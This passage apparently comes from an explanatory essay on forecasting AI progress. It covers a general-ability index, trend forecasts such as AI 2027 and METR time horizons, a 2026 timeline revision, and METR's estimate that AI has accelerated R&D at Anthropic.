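If researchers tested children aged 4 to 14 on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, the results would be strongly correlated, because older children do better at all three. A factor analysis would find one dominant factor, but that factor would mostly be age, so it wouldn't show that arithmetic and jumping use the same ability. Comparing children of the same age would be a better test of whether they do.

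Kearns did a similar analysis of scores from a public ranking of freely available models. His statistical model treats a language model's size as an influence on its abilities rather than as an ability itself. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the method Ruan's team used.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the number of parameters explained only about 25 percent of the variation in the common factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. The amount and quality of training also matter, and they can raise many scores together. Forecasters can still use the index if larger models are better at nearly everything, because developers can build larger models. But if the index mainly reflects inputs such as model size and training, its future growth depends on how much more developers can increase them.

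A common factor would also mean less among models than among the people Boring wrote about. Kearns points out that language models may not form a population as people do. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and new models replace old ones so quickly that a pattern found one year may not hold the next.

Models' scores can move together without any shared ability. Suppose a company collects new training tasks in mathematics, programming and law every year. Its models' scores in all three will rise together, although the training in law may do nothing for mathematics. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, but scores in a fourth field for which nobody collected tasks might not improve at all. To find out whether the models have a shared ability, researchers would have to check whether the index predicts results in fields that developers haven't trained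 for.

### Forecasts from trend lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known trend forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used for training multiplied by improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. Each factor was growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold, or 10,000-fold in four years. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a clever high-school student. He thought another jump of that size would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

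The growth in computing power is easy to measure, but the steps from preschooler to student to researcher come from an analogy. GPT-4 knew more law than most high-school students but was worse than many preschoolers at learning a new game. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models, so equal increases in effective compute needn't produce equal steps from preschooler to researcher. His deadline hasn't passed, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right.

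*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, is easier to grade because it contains many dated predictions. In it, AI systems fully automate programming early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take about 18. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

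This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, but the forecasters graded it themselves, and the result depends on how they averaged. Averaging the individual predictions rather than the categories raises the 2025 result from 65 to 75 percent. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The scenario's benchmark predictions could be close to right even if its account of research is wrong.

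The same group's formal model originally forecast the automation of programming by extending METR's time horizons. The forecasters had to estimate how long a horizon an AI system would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of this horizon from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He also shortened the assumed doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4. These changes were the main reasons his median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

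The required horizon is more of a judgment than a measurement, since one impressive model can lead forecasters to cut it by two-thirds. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists among the method's "huge weaknesses" that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, which are more clearly connected to automation but depend partly on what employees report.

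A forecaster can use a trend without expecting it to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Part of the fast growth came from companies devoting a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 1 percent to 50 percent is a 50-fold increase, but after that the share can at most double.

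### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean that a company would rather rely on the system alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would come close to general superiority, will arrive before 2028.

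METR's study of Anthropic, published five days earlier, was the most important reason. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

The researchers then made new forecasts in several ways. If recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, continues in a straight line, it will reach the goal by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the speedups that employees report gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median forecast was February 2027.

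The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from data about Anthropic and would share any error in those data. The last method also uses a model whose predictions the new evidence had just shown to be badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion. Discarding the model's slower runs is only one way to repair it, and the fault may lie in an assumption that all the runs share.

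The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also takes the risk of superintelligence very seriously, replied in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50 percent, but not far below. He warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Other forecasters give much later dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060. The definition was demanding, because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

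The dates also assume that science continues without major disruption. The researchers gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2027. Part of the roughly two-decade gap between the two forecasts may come from the survey's age and its definition. The researchers answered about three years before METR's study came out, and their definition includes physical tasks, which AI that could do all white-collar work might still fail.

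### Why forecasters disagree

People who expect models to overtake humans soon often argue that progress has no particular reason to slow at the human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the difference between a slow learner and Einstein looks enormous to us but may be small within the full range of possible minds, so a steadily improving machine could cross it quickly. Progress in predicting text and in chess supports his argument, since neither slowed when machines reached the level of the best people. In both cases, though, the training signal didn't depend on human judgment. Where developers rely on people to rate a model's work, the model may stop improving once the raters can no longer tell good work from better work.

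The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on the gap between what AI can do and how it is used. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies have to develop products, make them reliable and reorganise work around them, which took decades with electricity. The economy so far is consistent with their argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity are still small.

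Slow adoption matters less inside AI companies, because they can use a new model in their research before anyone else can buy it and have strong reasons to reorganise their work around it.

Other critics think language models lack a kind of learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that a system can't learn from text alone how the physical world behaves or how to plan actions in it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from what people wrote instead of from the consequences of their own actions, and that they stop learning when people start using them. If either is right, the index could keep rising without models gaining the missing ability, because few of its benchmarks would require it.

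Developers have partly addressed Sutton's objection. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a model on the results of its own attempts, and recent models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things. But they kept what they learned in notes and temporary memory, and started the next game with their networks unchanged. An employee who could retain what they learned last month only by rereading notes would find many jobs difficult.

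The objection to Sam Altman's formula, that nobody has shown intelligence to have a scale with equal steps, also applies to the index. The formula for the expected score can also be written as

score = e^C / (e^C + e^D)

We could therefore call e^C the ability and e^D the difficulty and get the same predictions. On that scale, the three models in the example have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 3. Progress that is steady on the old scale accelerates on the new one, and we can't tell from test scores which scale is right.

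This is a reason to be careful with claims that models are twice as intelligent, or will be by some date. The index still has uses, because the order of the models and the date of any sudden change in pace are the same on both scales.

### AI that helps build AI

Models might eventually surpass people in general ability even if their abilities are very uneven today. AI research contains many well-specified tasks, such as making a training program run faster, finding out why it crashed, or testing which of ten training recipes lowers the loss most. Models that become excellent at these tasks but remain poor at the rest of the job could still shorten the time it takes to build the next model. That model might do more of the research and shorten the time again, until a successor could also do the open-ended work. Step 3 of the inference would then be false of today's models, but the conclusion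 would still come true.

The best evidence on whether this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and received no payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

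METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

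Most of the evidence behind these conclusions is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the study harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and, as The Indian Express quotes him, would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

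80,000 Hours reports a different reading of the published scores from the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and a jump in the middle of a graph makes the line through it steeper. Allowing for the jump, Ord estimates that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the slope of METR's new line at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. Anthropic reported earlier that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above its previous trend, while the smaller Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above. Subtracting 5.8 from a year's gain of 29 leaves about 23 points, or 1.5 times the earlier pace. dprkay redrew the graph with both a jump and a steeper slope and got 1.63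 times.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Range across METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Ord, allowing for a jump | about 1.4 times |
| dprkay, with a jump and a steeper slope | 1.63 times |

All of these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's scores probably did rise faster, but it is uncertain how much faster and what this means for the whole industry. The estimate is lower when all developers' models are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because its models are less closely tuned to the benchmarks. Infobae also reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

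Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, and METR said the unpublished evidence strengthened its belief in the speedup. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't judge which interpretation is best, so for now they can rely only on METR's reputation and its lack of a financial stake.

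### Whether AI caused the speedup

It is harder to show that AI caused most of the speedup than to show that the speedup happened. Scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which fits the claim. But 80,000 Hours reports that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, though it couldn't explain why the acceleration lasted.

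The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch index also roughly doubled, but in 2024, when the company introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI assistants, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. On this account, each company sped up once, and the rise in the industry's best score didn't speed up a second time.

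This explanation accounts for both changes without secret evidence, which makes it a strong competitor, but it is compatible with METR's view. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and its 80 percent figure applies only to the acceleration still present in October 2026. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster pace, and AI assistants could now be sustaining it.

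Higher spending is another possible cause. The five largest American technology companies that build data centres had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but researchers also use computing power for experiments, and even steady progress has needed rapidly growing inputs. Spending over the first nine months of 2026 equalled 2.3 percent of American GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would exceed 18 percent in three years, which is hardly possible. A forecaster who extends the trend beyond then has to assume that better algorithms or AI researchers will replace much of the growth in spending.

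### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.) Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, better algorithms must contribute three to double the total to four, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. The smaller compute's share, the closer this factor is to two.

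Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output grows with the square root of labour when the computing power for experiments stays the same. Doubling output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers the equivalent of about ten times their labour.

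In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave a similar answer, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them, and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same amount. The developers who felt faster while AI slowed them down are another reason to doubt the estimates. The match with Cotra's figure is also loose, since her result depends heavily on the square root, which she chose for simplicity.

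Her calculation also implies that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. So a line that gets steeper and then stays straight could mean that reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a single lasting boost, or that AI's help is growing only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. If the line instead keeps getting steeper while spending and computing power grow as before, nostalgebraist's explanation will become much less plausible.

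So far, AI has mostly sped up work with measurable results. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company finds promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Researchers can tell which ideas work from a training run or a benchmark, so Claude can contribute a great deal without good judgment of its own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Cheap experiments could make up for some of that weakness, because a researcher who can test a hundred ideas has less need to guess which one is best. They would help least with questions that take a full-sized training run to answer, since even a company that spends billions can afford only a few such runs a year.
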